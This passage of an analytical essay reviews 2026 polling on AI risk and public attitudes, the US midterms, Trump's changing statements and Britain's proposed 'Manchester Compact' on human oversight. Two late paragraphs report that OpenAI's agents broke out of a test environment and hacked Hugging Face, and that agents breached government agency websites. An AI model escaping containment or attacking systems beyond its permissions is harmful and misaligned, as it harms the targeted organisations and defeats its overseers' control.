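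How much people use AI relates to their attitudes differently from how well they understand it. In a February and March survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 34 per cent of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over ten years, compared with 47 per cent of light users and 46 per cent of non-users. Heavy use may make people more hopeful, or hopeful people may use AI more. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup found the opposite pattern between countries, with people in wealthy countries with many daily users tending to be more afraid of the future. So giving more people access wouldn't necessarily make a country more relaxed about AI.

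### What the polls asked

In a late September 2026 AP-NORC poll of Americans, 64 per cent described the pace of AI development as "too fast", 27 per cent as "about right" and 8 per cent as "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. Because the question said "could potentially", a person who put the chance of disaster at one in a hundred could honestly say she was somewhat concerned.

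Polls that asked people to judge the size of the risk produced quite different results. The table adds three polls: one of registered voters from Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), one by Politico that Blaze Media reported, and one by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos from The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

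| Source | Month in 2026 | View of AI | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | May–June | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27 |
| Blaze Media | September | AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73 |
| The Pulse of NH | October | The growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 33 |

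A campaigner could therefore cite a real poll to claim that either a quarter or three quarters of Americans fear extinction. The answers on offer also affect the results of milder questions. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when they can. In Pew's poll 37 per cent did, and only 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, and 34 per cent said more good. Negative views were still more common than positive ones in all five surveys.

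Opinion also varies by region. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covers 32 countries, finds that people in Asia and Latin America are more excited about AI, while Europeans and North Americans are more nervous. The earlier Ipsos survey that Tully and colleagues used was about products and services, and someone can be excited about those and still fear superintelligence. Americans made a similar distinction in the ABC poll, where half said AI was good for them personally but only 42 per cent said it was good for society.

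Public attention to AI risk surged in September 2026, after current and former Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill everyone and Amodei called for slower development. Yet the share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast hardly changed. It was already 63 per cent in a February survey (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026) and 71 per cent in a May poll (YouGov, 2026). In 2023, a poll by a think tank that favours caution found that 72 per cent of voters wanted to slow AI down (Axios, *Exclusive poll*, 2023).

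These polls used different wording, so a question repeated by the same pollster is a better test. In March, 55 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). After the September warnings, the figure was 53 per cent. On this question, opinion of AI worsened before the surge of attention, not during it.

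### From worry to action

By early 2026 most Americans were familiar with AI products. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* reports that 78 per cent had heard at least a moderate amount about AI and 67 per cent had used it at least a few times in the past month. Many also believed in extreme dangers, but that belief had little effect on their political priorities. In Jain's poll 27 per cent of voters thought extinction was likely, but 25 per cent thought so without putting AI among their two most important issues. That leaves only about 2 per cent who did both. Since 6 per cent of all voters put AI among their top two issues, roughly two thirds of that group didn't think AI was likely to wipe out humanity.

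People may give a danger low priority because they can't see what to do about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Los Angeles Times that he could imagine self-driving trucks running day and night on his local motorway, and that he had no control over what happened. In a December 2025 poll, voters split over who should oversee AI, with 28 per cent choosing the technology industry itself, 26 per cent state governments and 24 per cent Congress (Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI better, a larger share than trusted either one.

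People can still judge a specific proposal when asked about it. In a 2025 University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults, 79 per cent supported government certification of AI models and 78 per cent supported audits of systems already in use, including large majorities in both parties (RCR Wireless, *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation*, 2025). In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

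These answers don't look like panic. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in mid-September that Americans wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely, partly because they thought the country had to compete with China. Wording matters too, since 30 per cent told Quinnipiac that companies should stop developing powerful systems, but only until someone could evaluate their safety. Most of the rest preferred to slow down. However, people who support a safety standard in a poll might feel differently if it made their own AI tools worse or more expensive.

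### Politics after September 2026

In November Democrats won both houses of Congress. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The September warnings were mostly about other dangers. The campaign issues were already common worries in March, when 70 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities and 65 per cent opposed building a data centre in their community.

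The AI publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Democrats' victory is therefore poor evidence of a backlash against AI. The industry's campaign groups did badly and groups favouring safety rules did well, but in such a strong year for one party, a group's results depend heavily on which candidates it backed.

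WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. According to Transformer, strong legislation has become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it. Hearings would be a form of preparation, because they make politicians learn about AI and force companies to answer questions. But members of Congress had proposed many measures before the election, and none was likely to pass soon.

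Trump's statements changed several times that autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. The same month he met technology leaders at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. On 4 October he announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed any form of robust regulation, Bloomberg reported.

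Public pressure may explain some of this, since 67 per cent of Americans disapproved of how the president was handling AI and an election was close. But in July OpenAI's agents had also broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and agents from major companies had breached the websites of several government agencies. He could have set up a task force in response to these attacks even if voters had never heard of them. His position on binding rules seems to have changed much less than his tone.

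Britain's response was more like the preparation Forethought has in mind. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. His office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

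A shared duty to report incidents could give governments earlier warning of trouble, but so far the compact is only a proposal. It may also delay British rules. According to Business Quarter, Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. If the negotiations take years, Britain could go that long with neither the principles nor the law.

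So far, public attention has led to some preparation and some backlash, and much of the preparation consists of promises. The effect of this attention is hard to separate from that of other events in those months. Burnham was already due to take on the G20 presidency, and opposition to data centres had grown quickly since the spring. Even OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra may have had little to do with public concern, because its agents had hacked another company two months earlier.
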